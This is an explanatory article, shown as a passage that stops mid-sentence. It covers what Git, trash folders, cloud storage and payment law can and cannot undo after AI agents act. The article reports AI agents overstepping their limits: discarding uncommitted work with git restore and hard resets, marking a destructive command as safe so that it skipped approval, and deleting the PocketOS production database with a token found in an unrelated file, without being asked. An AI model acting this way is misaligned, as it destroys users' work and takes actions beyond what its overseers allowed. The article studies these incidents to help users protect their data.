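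Suppose the last commit of a shop's price list has a kettle at $30. The owner changes the price to $32, runs `git add`, then changes the price again to $35. The committed price is still $30, the staged price is $32 and the working price is $35. If she runs a plain `git commit`, Git records $32, and the $35 exists only in her working file.

Git has no copy of the untracked and ignored files in a project folder. Untracked files are those nobody has added to Git, such as a page the owner created this morning. Ignored files match a list of names that Git should leave out, where programmers commonly put password files.

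When a branch moves to a different commit, the old commit usually stays on disk for a while. Git's reflog, a local record of where the branch has pointed, lets the user find the old commit and return to it. A remote is another copy of the repository, usually on a hosting service such as GitHub. It receives commits only when someone pushes them, and an ordinary push doesn't send the staging area, the stashes or the reflog.

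### One repository and five commands

Suppose the shop's repository has six files in different states when the agent decides to clean up the repository. Each command in the table runs on the repository in that starting state.

| File | State | `git reset --hard` | `git clean -fd` | `git stash`, then `git stash drop` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Committed and pushed | Safe | Safe | Safe |
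| Delivery page | Committed today, not pushed | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Price list | Edited since the last commit, not staged | Edits lost | Safe | Edits removed; `git fsck` may find them |
| Returns page | New and staged | Deleted; `git fsck` may find the contents | Safe | Removed; `git fsck` may find it |
| Trade page | New and untracked | Safe, unless in the way | Deleted | Safe |
| Password file | Ignored | Safe, unless in the way | Safe, unless the agent adds `-x` | Safe |

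A hard reset discards all changes to tracked files, according to Git's documentation. It also deletes any untracked file that is in the way of a tracked one, for example when the agent resets to an older commit that contains a file with the same name.

*Re: Git reset --hard with staged changes*, a message on Git's mailing list, describes how a hard reset leaves a new file, such as the returns page, in place while it is untracked but deletes it once the user has staged it. Staging also saves a copy of the file's contents in Git, which `git fsck`, a command that looks for data no branch refers to, may be able to find. Git has no such copy of the unstaged price edits.

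`git clean` removes the files that a reset leaves behind. By default, it deletes nothing without the `-f` option, according to the Git manual (2026). This may make a person pause, but an agent only has to add the option to the command. With `-x`, it also deletes ignored files, and without `-d` it normally doesn't go into untracked folders. Coddy's tutorial *git reset hard* recommends running a reset and then a clean to discard all local changes. An agent that did this in the shop's repository would remove the price edits, the returns page and the trade page.

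Other commands affect commits, so even committed work may need a second copy:

| Command | What goes missing | Where a copy may survive |
|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard origin/main` | Today's delivery commit, and the uncommitted work that any hard reset discards | The reflog, for the commit only |
| A history rewrite that removes a file | That file, in every commit | A remote or another copy made before the rewrite |
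| `git push --force` | Commits on the remote that the agent's branch lacks | The repository of anyone who already had them |

The first command makes the branch match the last known state of the remote, which never contained the delivery commit. The owner can find the commit in the reflog and return to it.

A history rewrite is more dangerous because it can also change backup copies. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, a programmer describes telling Claude Code to override the history to remove one file completely. The agent made a backup branch, then ran filter-repo, a tool that rewrites a repository's commits. The tool also rewrote the backup branch, leaving both branches at the same commit. The programmer had never pushed the code to GitHub, and blames the loss mostly on "a series of operator errors".

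A backup branch is still within the agent's reach because it is only a second name inside the same repository. The repository is within reach too, because Git normally keeps the history in a hidden folder inside the project. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation of a deletion command that accidentally included a user's entire home directory. A command like that also deletes the commits in any repository stored there.

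A remote would survive this, but only if the agent can't overwrite it. An agent on the owner's laptop may be able to use her saved login. If it rewrites the history and force-pushes, the remote will have the same damage. She can prevent this by keeping the login away from the agent, or by having the hosting service refuse force pushes to the branch.

### Agents that discarded uncommitted work

On vendors' forums, users have reported several losses of uncommitted work. In the best-confirmed case, a Cursor user showed the agent a list of changed files and told it not to commit some of them, according to *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*. The agent ran `git restore`, which returned those files to their committed versions, and the user lost several new bibliography entries. A Cursor employee confirmed from a screenshot that the agent had run the command and called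 this a known issue.

The user wanted to keep the edits out of the next commit, and the agent did so by destroying them. The employee suggested turning off Auto-Run, the setting that lets the agent run commands without asking, and committing before any task that involves Git. The employee also suggested a written rule against destructive commands, but warned that it was no guarantee.

Prejsnar (2026), in *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, reported a larger loss in Cursor. Several subagents edited the same files at once and overwrote each other's work. The attempted recovery reportedly used a hard reset and a clean, which wiped out earlier uncommitted work and instruction files nobody had ever committed. The agent then rewrote the lost code without asking.

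In its reply, Cursor accepted this account and blamed Auto-Run combined with subagents sharing one working tree. It said Git usually can't recover work lost to these two commands, and recommended the editor's Timeline, which keeps its own file snapshots, and Windows' file history. It also said Cursor's checkpoints don't cover the side effects of terminal commands, a limit missing from its agent documentation.

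In a third Cursor case, the work was recoverable but the cause remains unknown. Razumovskiy (2026) reported in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* that uncommitted changes to 45 files were moved into a stash on 28 March 2026, about two and a half hours into a session. His logs indicate that the agent was only reading code at the time, and it then kept working on the old versions of the files. Someone dropped the stash before the team realised they needed it, but `git fsck` still found its contents.

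Razumovskiy asked whether Cursor's checkpoint system had done this, but the rule he wrote for his agent stated it as fact. Cursor staff replied that checkpoints are separate from Git and never use its stash. They thought a bug had probably caused an internal operation to run the commands, but they had not found which operation. His rule is a rare record of a user's mistaken belief about a checkpoint feature, though he blamed the feature for losing work rather than overestimating what it could undo.

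Nobody has verified two other reports:

- A Cursor user asked for the syntax of a Git command on a colleague's behalf. According to *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, the agent answered, then ran the reset on the user's own project and destroyed hours of work. The user remembered writing an instruction against destructive commands in the settings, but the box for it had since disappeared.
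- In *Antigravity is ....., pretends it panics*, a user of Google's Antigravity posted a transcript in which the agent admits to running `git checkout` over uncommitted work in three files. It also admits to marking the command as safe to run without approval. The agent offers to write the lost code back from its record of the changes. The thread contains no reply from Google.

In the Antigravity transcript, the agent's stated reason was to undo its own bad code quickly. The destructive commands in Prejsnar's report were also part of a recovery. A third user complained in *Agent trying to do git diff/git status* that the agent treated their manual edits as unintended changes and tried to revert them. If these accounts are right, agents sometimes destroy work while trying to repair it.

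Using Git to undo an agent's edit can also erase the user's own work, because Git has no record of the file just before the edit unless someone made one. Suppose a shop owner commits at 9:00 and edits her price list by hand until 11:00. At 11:05, the agent makes a bad edit to the same file, notices, and runs `git checkout` to undo it. If nobody has staged the file since 9:00, the command restores the 9:00 version, removing both the agent's mistake and the owner's two hours of work. If she had committed at 11:00, the same command would have removed only the agent's edit.

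Anthropic has since changed Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent act without asking about each step. The mode now blocks `git reset --hard`, `git clean`, `git stash drop` and one form of `git checkout` unless the user asked to discard local work. This is better than a written rule because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, but it can still fail if the software misinterprets the user's request.

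### A loss blamed on the wrong program

Complaints like these can misidentify the cause. In late March 2026, a Claude Code user reported that the program was running a hard reset every ten minutes and deleting uncommitted work. The report became issue 40710 on the product's public tracker, and mthwsjc_ (2026) posted it to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo*.

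The evidence for the claim looked strong. *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) listed more than 95 reflog entries at exact ten-minute intervals, a live test in which an edited file reverted on schedule, and monitoring that found no program except Claude Code touching the repository. It presented the claim as fact and proposed a better design for the synchronisation feature supposedly responsible.

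Claude Code had no such feature. The reporter later traced the resets to a tool of their own that they were running on the same computer for testing. Each time it checked the remote for changes, it reset the project folder to match.

The reflog had correctly recorded the resets and their times, but it doesn't identify the program that ran them. The process monitoring could also have missed them, because it checked for running Git commands every 0.1 seconds and, as one Hacker News commenter pointed out, a Git command can finish in less time than that. Another commenter, Jarred, correctly stated that Claude Code contained no code to run this reset, but wrongly guessed that the developer had scheduled the agent to do it. Closing Claude Code for ten minutes would have shown that the resets continued without it.

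Razumovskiy's evidence has a similar weakness. His logs show when the stash appeared and rule out several explanations, but they don't identify the program that created it. He also said that Cursor's own agent had collected all the debugging information. For a user deciding how to protect her work, it hardly matters which program was responsible, because a forgotten script puts uncommitted edits at as much risk as an agent does.

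### Why users misjudge what Git has saved

Perez De Rosso and Jackson, in *Purposes, Concepts, Misfits, and a Redesign of Git* (2016), argue that a commit serves two conflicting purposes, which may explain why people leave hours of work uncommitted even though commits are effective. A commit protects work against loss, which is a reason to commit often. It also groups related changes into a meaningful unit, which is a reason to wait until the unit is complete. Someone halfway through a long task must either record unfinished work and tidy it up later, or leave it unprotected.

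This affects agent users in particular. The shop owner may ask an agent for help when she is stuck halfway, with half a day of edits that aren't ready to commit. Git protects uncommitted edits least, so she could lose them even if she knows what Git protects.

Other users may believe that Git has saved something it hasn't. The word "tracked" suggests that Git keeps a file's changes, but Git only detects that the file has changed, and the user still has to stage and commit each new version. The term has also been hard to define in Git's documentation. When a user asked for the description of the hard reset to define "tracked file", Hamano (2016), Git's maintainer, answered that it "is a file that is not untracked, I think", and listed four cases.

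To check whether such problems trouble real users, Perez De Rosso and Jackson reviewed about 2,400 popular questions about Git on the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. They found 41 that clearly matched one of the seven design problems they had identified. Seven of the questions were about saving work, including several about how to back up a repository and one, "Why does git commit not save my changes?", that had more than 142,000 views. The researchers left out doubtful cases, so 41 is probably an undercount. But people ask about what confuses them, so the count can't be used to estimate how many Git users hold a mistaken belief.

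They also watched 11 people carry out tasks in Git and in Gitless, their simplified redesign, which has no staging area. All the participants had used Git before, and none described themselves as novices. Two of the tasks are relevant to undo:

| Task | Succeeded in Git | Succeeded in Gitless |
|---|---:|---:|
| Create a file, track it, edit it again and commit all the changes | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
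| Undo a commit that nobody had pushed, as if it had never existed | 7 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

In the first task, one participant, a regular Git user, made the $32 and $35 mistake by forgetting to stage the second edit. The commands the researchers had supplied for checking the result showed the difference, but the participant moved on without fixing it.

The sample is very small, and the researchers designed the tasks to be awkward in Git. But they recruited through a mailing list at an MIT computer science lab, so the participants were probably more skilled than many people who now build software with agents. The study shows that experienced users can be wrong about what a commit contains. MIT CSAIL's *Gitless* page lists the project as no longer active, and Git still has its staging area.

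Agents could add to the confusion by running Git themselves. If an agent reports, "I added the new returns page to Git", the owner may well think the page is safe. But the agent may only have staged it, in which case a hard reset would delete it. Nobody in the 2016 study worked with an agent, so this is an inference from how people handled their own commands.

At least one developer trusts agents to some extent because of Git. P12, in Salerno and colleagues' interviews, uses Git along with backups so that an agent's mistakes are recoverable. A Cursor user in *Closing agent chats causes git to revert or add changes* describes relying on Git as "a source of truth", staging the code that works and discarding the rest. Staging is weak protection, since a single hard reset clears the staging area. These two accounts don't show how many developers trust agents because of Git. A survey could ask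 developers why they trust agents, then show them the six files in the shop's repository and ask which would survive each command.

### What Git never held

Even if every change is committed, Git can restore only the contents of files. Programmers often keep files in Git that describe or change something outside it, and they can easily assume, mistakenly, that restoring the file also restores what it describes or changed.

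Git can't undo the effects of a database migration, which is code that changes a database's structure. Suppose an agent writes a migration that removes the trade discount column from a shop's customer records, commits the code and runs it on the production database. If the owner disagrees and reverts the commit, Git removes the migration code but doesn't restore the column or its data.

| Moment | Migration code in Git's latest version | Discount column in the database |
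|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's work | Absent | Present, with a discount for each trade customer |
| After the agent's work | Present | Gone |
| After the owner reverts the commit | Absent | Still gone |

The repository looks as it did before, but the website may now fail because its code again expects a column that no longer exists. Programmers often write code that reverses a migration. It could recreate the column, but it could not fill in the discounts unless something had saved them. If the reverse code was in the same commit, the owner has also removed it from her working tree, although she can retrieve it from the history. To recover the discounts, she needs a database backup or a point-in-time restore.

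Git can't restore data that was stored only on a deleted cloud server. Programmers who use Terraform, a tool for managing cloud resources, describe their servers in text files and commit those files to Git. If an agent runs `terraform destroy`, they can recreate the servers from those files, but they can't recover the data. Claude Code's auto mode now blocks this command, and the equivalents in two similar tools, unless the user asked to destroy that specific group of resources.

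Git's record of earlier versions makes exposed passwords harder to remove. If the agent commits the shop's password file and pushes it to a public repository, deleting the file in a later commit leaves it readable in the earlier one. Rewriting the history and force-pushing can remove the file from the repository's branches, but not from the computer of anyone who has already copied it, so the owner has to change the passwords. If she also asks the agent to clean up the history, she is requesting the kind of rewrite that overwrote the backup branch in the Claude Code case.

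Reverting a commit doesn't change a published website until someone deploys the reverted version. If the agent's commit included a script that emailed customers, Git can restore or remove the script, but it can't recall the emails because they were never stored in the repository.

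## Why deletions by agents can bypass the trash

Git can't restore a supplier's invoice that an agent deleted from the shop owner's inbox, or a contract it deleted from her online storage. Most people rely on the trash to get items like these back. When the owner deletes a message in Gmail, it moves to a trash folder, where she can recover it. This is a soft delete, in which the software hides or marks the item but keeps it recoverable for a set time called the retention period. A permanent delete removes the item at once.

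The trash holds the item itself, not a second copy. Once the retention period ends, or if a program deletes the item without moving it to the trash, the owner needs another copy, such as a backup or a snapshot. A snapshot records the contents of a disk or database at one moment but, unlike a proper backup, may be stored on the same system as the original.

Whether a deleted item goes to the trash often depends on the interface or command used to delete it. People mostly delete things by pressing buttons, which software companies design to allow for mistakes. Agents often run commands or send requests to an API (application programming interface), which lets one program operate another. An item that goes to the trash when deleted with a button may bypass it when deleted with a command or an API request.

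### Two ways to delete the same item

The table shows four systems that have both routes. Amazon S3 is a file storage service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and its versioning setting keeps earlier versions of each file.

| System | Recoverable deletion | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail API | `messages.trash` | `messages.delete` |
| Google Drive API | `files.update`, with `trashed` set to true | `files.delete` |
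| Linux desktop | Moving the file to the trash | `rm` |
| Amazon S3 with versioning | DELETE without a version ID | DELETE with a version ID |

Google warns developers in its documentation for `messages.delete` that they can't undo the operation, and recommends `messages.trash` instead. A program can call `messages.delete` only if the user has given it full access to her mailbox. `messages.trash` also works with `gmail.modify`, a narrower permission that lets a program read, write and send email but not permanently delete it.

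The owner can therefore stop an agent from bypassing Gmail's trash by granting it only the narrower permission. Google then refuses any request to delete mail permanently, whatever the agent decides. The narrower permission still lets the agent email all her customers, though.

A user may not see the names of Gmail's trash and delete calls, because companies that connect agents to Gmail give the calls their own labels. BlinkOps' *Delete Gmail Message* describes an action that deletes permanently. In Gmail itself, "delete" means "move to trash", so a user who knows only Gmail's button could easily approve the action by mistake. OpenWork Labs' *Move a Gmail message to trash* describes a safer action that is clearly named for its result and requires the user's explicit confirmation.

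In Google Drive, a program can restore a trashed file within 30 days by setting `trashed` to false. But `files.delete` skips the trash, and calling it on a folder also deletes everything inside that the user owns. Drive's permissions give less protection than Gmail's, because even a permission that limits a program to particular files allows it to delete those files permanently.

An agent can have a good reason to skip Drive's trash. Drive limits how many items an account can hold, and Google says moving files to the trash generally doesn't free up space once a user reaches the limit. If the owner asks an agent to make room, it may have to delete something permanently.

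On a Linux desktop, users can restore files that were moved to the trash, but `rm` removes files from the file system directly, as `git clean` does with untracked files. According to GNU coreutils' *rm(1)*, it might be possible to recover some of the contents "given sufficient expertise and/or time", which is much harder than restoring a file from the trash. The deletion command that Willison quotes, which included a user's home directory, would also have bypassed the trash.

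Press reports mention larger losses, but they are poor evidence about whether agents' deletions bypass the trash. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* mentions Google's Antigravity agent wiping a user's hard drive. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* mentions Claude Code deleting nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds. Neither article explains how the agent deleted the files or whether the user looked in the recycle bin.

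Versioned storage is the least intuitive of the four. In Amazon S3, as AWS explains, a DELETE request without a version ID adds a delete marker, which hides the file but leaves its versions in place. Suppose the shop keeps an old and a new photo of the blue kettle as two versions of one file, and an agent sends three requests in a row:

| Request | Versions in storage afterwards | Photo on the website |
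|---|---|---|
| None yet | Old photo, new photo | New |
| DELETE without a version ID | Old photo, new photo, delete marker | Missing |
| DELETE with the marker's ID | Old photo, new photo | New |
| DELETE with the new photo's ID | Old photo | Old |

The last two requests use the same command with different IDs, but one restores the new photo and the other destroys it. An owner watching the agent would see it run "delete" both times and could tell the requests apart only by recognising a long ID.

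A plain DELETE isn't safe either if the bucket's owner has suspended versioning. The delete marker then replaces any version that S3 stored without a unique ID, and that version's content is lost, according to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*. Users who turned on versioning may not know that a colleague has since suspended it.

Google and AWS document that agents can delete data either recoverably or permanently. How often agents delete permanently is unknown and probably depends heavily on which calls their developers made available.

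### The PocketOS database

The same difference between a button and an API caused one of the best-known agent accidents of 2026. PocketOS, which makes software for managing car rental firms' reservations, payments and vehicles, kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. On 24 April, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted that database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

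The company's founder published his account the next day. As Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, tells it, the deletion happened in four steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, which is a virtual disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
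3. It searched for an API token, a string that works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to call `volumeDelete`. The volume held the production database, and Railway's API deleted it without asking for confirmation.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. He had not known that the token could delete a volume, and writes that he would never have stored it if he had. He claims that every Railway token gives full access, while Railway claims that narrower tokens existed but that its website didn't make clear which one to pick.

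Crane also found that his volume backups were gone. He quotes Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and concludes that Railway stored the backups in the volume they were meant to protect. He doesn't say directly what he had believed before, but he probably expected them to survive, because he complains that the documentation buried this and that calling such copies backups is misleading. If so, he overestimated what he could recover, though from a backup rather than through an agent's undo feature.

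The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, but his customers lost all reservations made since then. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had an account in the restored database, but Stripe, the payment company, was still billing them.

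He was also wrong to conclude that the recent data was gone. On 27 April, he announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Some reports cover only the events before the recovery, including HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, which puts the loss at an estimated three months of data.

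In Railway's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that customers who deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway's website for managing projects, had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The API deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway treated the agent's request like one from any other program with a valid token.

The recovery was possible because Railway held copies that Crane couldn't see. Abdelwahab describes two kinds of backup: those that customers schedule themselves, and "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site for every customer in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. He says the API call also marked the customer's backups as deleted, which made them look unavailable on the website. He doesn't specify whether Railway restored Crane's own backups, which the website no longer listed, or a copy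 that Crane had no way to access.

Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay and now delays the deletion of backups as well, which removes the problem PocketOS ran into. The changes came too late for at least one other customer. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a user reported calling `volumeDelete` on the wrong volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, and asked whether any snapshot survived. A Railway employee replied that the API deletes volumes immediately, that this was documented, and that the 48-hour delay described elsewhere in the documentation applied only to the dashboard.

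antjanlaban doesn't mention an agent, so the missing delay could trap people too. The employee's reply also offered no recovery and didn't mention disaster backups. It may be that nobody checked, or that Railway had no usable copy in this case. Railway's blog post doesn't explain why the two customers got such different answers.

Users can also believe that an agent has destroyed data when it hasn't. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), a customer with no backup complained that Railway's agent had erased a volume and created a new one. Railway's support bot pointed out that the customer's screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded". Railway's agent prepares destructive changes for the user to review, and nobody had applied these. A user who made the same mistake but had an old backup might restore it over good data.

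### A television season with no working backup

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. The newspaper's sources claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, has moved the season's start from 22 November to 2027. Several hundred days of work were lost, according to Aftonbladet, as quoted by TechRadar.

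TV4 disputes the agent's role. It first confirmed only a technical breakdown. Its programme director then said that no AI agent had acted independently, and after an investigation TV4 blamed "the human factor" rather than AI, as Tom's Hardware reports. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, the director's remarks leave some AI involvement possible. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, so the case is weak evidence about agents.

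The incident is much better evidence about backups. TV4 acknowledges that Mastiff's backup system failed. The season can still be cut again because the raw footage survived. If the backup had worked, the editors could have restored most of their work no matter who or what deleted it.

News reports tend to describe PocketOS and *The Challenge Sverige* as the same accident, but they went wrong in different places:

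| | PocketOS | *The Challenge Sverige* |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what deleted the work | An agent, on both sides' accounts | Disputed |
| Delay before permanent deletion | None through the API | Not reported |
| Backup | Railway held a usable copy | Failed |
| Result | Data back after about three days | Editors start again from raw footage |

A soft delete in Railway's API would have spared PocketOS those three days, because Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A working backup would have helped in both cases. The shop owner can often limit an agent's ability to delete things permanently by choosing its permissions, but she can find out whether a backup works only by restoring something from it.

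### After the retention period

A soft-deleted item can be restored only for a limited time, so a user's belief that she can get it back can become false. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy her Google Drive on 1 October. The agent moves 200 old files to the trash, including her contract with the Harbour Hotel, and tells her that she can restore anything she misses. She looks for the contract on 5 November. According to Google's help page, files in the trash are permanently deleted after 30 days, so the contract has been gone since the end of October.

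The agent used the safe call, and its report was true when she read it. She may also have understood how the trash works but not known that the contract was in it. People who delete files themselves usually have some idea of what they threw away. An owner who has only seen "I moved 200 old files to the trash" is less likely to notice a mistake before the month is over. This is an inference, since nobody has compared how quickly people notice mistakes in their own deletions and in an agent's.

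Shorter recovery periods give owners even less time to notice a deletion. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so the 48 hours under Railway's new rule would have ended on Sunday afternoon. That would have been enough time for Crane, but not for an owner who closed her laptop on Friday and opened it again on Monday. Railway emails a link for restoring the volume, which helps only if she reads the email before the 48 hours end.

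In Amazon S3, owners can set their own limit on how long old versions are kept. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* describes rules that permanently remove versions a newer one has replaced. These rules can save companies money on storage. But a rule may be years old by the time an agent overwrites a file, and the person who wrote it may have left.

The survey question "Can you restore a file that an agent moved to the trash?" has no single correct answer unless it states how long ago the agent moved the file. People who answer correctly about a file moved yesterday but wrongly about one moved last month are mistaken about how long the trash keeps files, and a better explanation of which deletions go to the trash wouldn't correct that.

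### Copies that only the provider can restore

PocketOS got its data back, but only with another party's help, which makes the deletion hard to recover rather than irreversible by Waghmare and Sufi's criteria. The recovery fell well short of exact restoration. Crane could not start it himself, he still had no answer more than 30 hours after the deletion, and it could not undo Saturday morning's disruption at the rental counters. His firm had also gone back to work on the three-month-old copy, so it would have had to merge any bookings made in the meantime with the recovered data.

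In a similar case, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it destroyed his production systems, including a database with years of course data. Metodo Viral, a second-hand source, reports that AWS's support staff helped recover the data.

Rescues like these can lead other customers to expect too much. After the PocketOS recovery, another Railway customer lost the tables of a production database to `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE`, a command that deletes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad, 2026), the customer, who had no backups of their own, asked Railway to check its disaster backups as it had for PocketOS. They cited Railway's blog post as saying that those backups had rescued PocketOS, but the post only implies this.

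The request was refused. According to the reply, the agent at PocketOS had deleted the volume, which is part of Railway's infrastructure and has its own safeguards. Here the volume was intact, and the database on it had carried out a valid command from its user. docrocket-mad accepted the distinction and hoped to rebuild the data from the logs in their own copy of the damaged database. They said the blog post had "arguably created the impression that Railway protects against more than it does".

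This is a rare record of someone overestimating recovery and naming the source of the belief. But it is a single case, the customer doesn't mention an agent, and the belief appeared only after the loss, so it can't have made them careless beforehand. Another customer replied in sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, that Crane's post about PocketOS had prompted them to add a further safeguard alongside Railway's standard backups.

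The limits of Railway's 48-hour delay are also hard to guess from its name. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, asked for help after accidentally replacing a volume. The reply offered the 48 hours only if the user had deleted the old volume, and not if they had wiped it. Together with the other threads, this gives four ways to lose the same customer records:

| What the agent or user does | 48-hour delay |
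|---|---|
| Deletes the volume in the dashboard | Yes |
| Deletes the volume through the API | Since the PocketOS case |
| Wipes the volume but keeps it | Apparently not |
| Deletes the tables inside the database | No |

An agent fixing a shop's database is more likely to change data inside it than to delete the disk that stores it, so the delay on disk deletions doesn't cover what may be the most common kind of accident. Before such a task, the owner can schedule backups and test one by restoring it, which she can't do with a copy that only Railway can see.

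## What consumers believe about reversing an agent's payment

PocketOS got its data back because Railway still had a copy. A mistaken payment can't be restored from a copy, because the money is in someone else's account. The payer gets it back only if the recipient returns it, a bank or card network reverses the payment, or someone else covers the loss.

Suppose the shop owner wants to see a musical on Saturday 14 November and gives her agent access to her personal credit card. The agent buys a non-refundable $400 ticket for Friday 13 November. There are five main ways to reverse a payment, and they depend on different people:

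| Route | Who decides | Grounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling an authorisation | The merchant | Any reason the merchant accepts | Until the merchant collects the money |
| Merchant refund | The merchant | Its own terms, or consumer law | Depends on the terms or the law |
| Card chargeback | The card issuer, then the card network if the merchant keeps contesting it | A reason in the network's rules, such as goods that never arrived | A deadline that depends on the network and the reason |
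| Reimbursement for fraud | The customer's bank or card issuer | The customer did not authorise the payment | In the US, generally 60 days from the statement that shows it |
| Recall of a bank transfer | Usually the recipient, whose bank passes on the request | A mistake or fraud | Best before the recipient moves the money |

An authorisation only reserves money on the card, so if the merchant cancels it in time, no payment takes place. The other four routes are forms of compensation, and they differ in who bears the loss. A chargeback takes the $400 from the merchant, while a bank that reimburses a fraud victim may have to pay the money itself.

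Chargebacks are possible because the buyer's and seller's banks have both agreed to the card network's rules. An instant transfer reaches the recipient's account within seconds, and there is usually no similar procedure for disputing a purchase.

Cryptocurrency payments can be even harder to reverse. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, describes x402, a protocol that lets agents pay websites in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. The payments settle instantly, and neither the buyer nor the seller has a right to reverse them. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze or unwind a transaction, but most require a request from a court or the authorities, which the agent's owner is unlikely to get for a theatre ticket.

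### Access without permission

The owner gave the agent access to her money but not permission to buy a ticket for the 13th. Whether the payment counts as unauthorised depends partly on the kind of account it came from.

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. Its definition of an unauthorised transfer (12 CFR 1005.2(m)), reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, has three conditions:

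- Someone other than the consumer initiated the transfer.
- That person had no actual authority to initiate it.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the "access device" to, unless she has told her bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access that the consumer can use to initiate transfers.

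If the owner had given the agent her debit card number, the exclusion would probably have applied. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, the law presumes that such a transfer is authorised even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. FBT Gibbons is slightly more cautious, concluding that the payment may not count as unauthorised if, for example, a consumer asks an agent for a replacement filter and it buys the wrong one at double the price. The firm says no regulator has yet addressed this gap.

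The wording still leaves room for argument, though the following are possible readings of the text and not rulings. The definition refers to a "person", which could mean the company that runs the agent, but software doesn't obviously qualify. Some newer payment schemes give the agent its own token instead of the card number, so a consumer could claim that she never handed over an access device. The condition about benefit could count against her, because a bank might argue that a ticket for the wrong night still has some value.

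The exclusion also matters when a user changes her mind. Turning off purchases in the agent's settings doesn't necessarily notify her bank, so if a fault causes the agent to pay again, the bank could still treat the payment as authorised. In a YouGov survey, about six in ten likely users of shopping agents wanted a "financial panic button" that would halt the AI's activity. Such a button could prevent further purchases, but it wouldn't recover money already spent.

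Regulation E can also apply to payment apps, since the CFPB's December 2021 guidance treats some providers of person-to-person payments as financial institutions under the regulation (Oklahoma Bankers Association, 2022). A user may therefore have a claim if a thief sends their money through such an app, but may face the same exclusion as a bank customer if their own agent sends too much. Even when a transfer is unauthorised, the consumer can be liable for a limited part of it if the institution has made the required disclosures, according to eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*.

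Credit cards come under a separate rule, Regulation Z. Goodwin explains that a credit card payment is authorised if the person who initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone may act for her. This arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the cardholder's claim that the payment was unauthorised looks weak here too. But even if the agent had authority, Regulation Z lets her dispute goods or services that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed.

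A business has less protection. If the shop's bank account had paid for the ticket, Regulation E would not have applied, because it protects consumer accounts. State law governs commercial payment orders and all wire transfers, and it lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure in advance. Goodwin says that if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A shop owner who has only disputed purchases on her personal card could easily miss this difference.

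The UK's competition regulator has said that existing consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system makes a decision, according to TechRound. The Treasury lists agent payments as an active policy area, along with reform of the rules on how customers prove their identity when paying. Neither statement settles who pays when an authorised agent buys a ticket for the wrong date.

### What the agent payment schemes record

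Payment and technology companies have responded largely by recording consent in more detail. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed digital statements called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the process when the user is present:

1. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant sends it a signed checkout listing them.
2. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen that must not rely on a language model.
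3. The user reviews the purchase there and signs a Checkout Mandate, which covers what she is buying, and a Payment Mandate, which covers paying for it.
4. The merchant verifies the first mandate. The provider of her payment details verifies the second before releasing them.
5. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If the user won't be present for a purchase, she signs a set of limits in advance. The agent then signs the final purchase with its own key, and the merchant and the payment companies must check that the purchase falls within her limits. Older accounts of AP2, including FBT Gibbons', call the signed limits the Intent Mandate and the signed purchase the Cart Mandate.

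How much this helps the owner depends on what she signed. Assume that her agent buys the ticket for the 13th in each of these cases:

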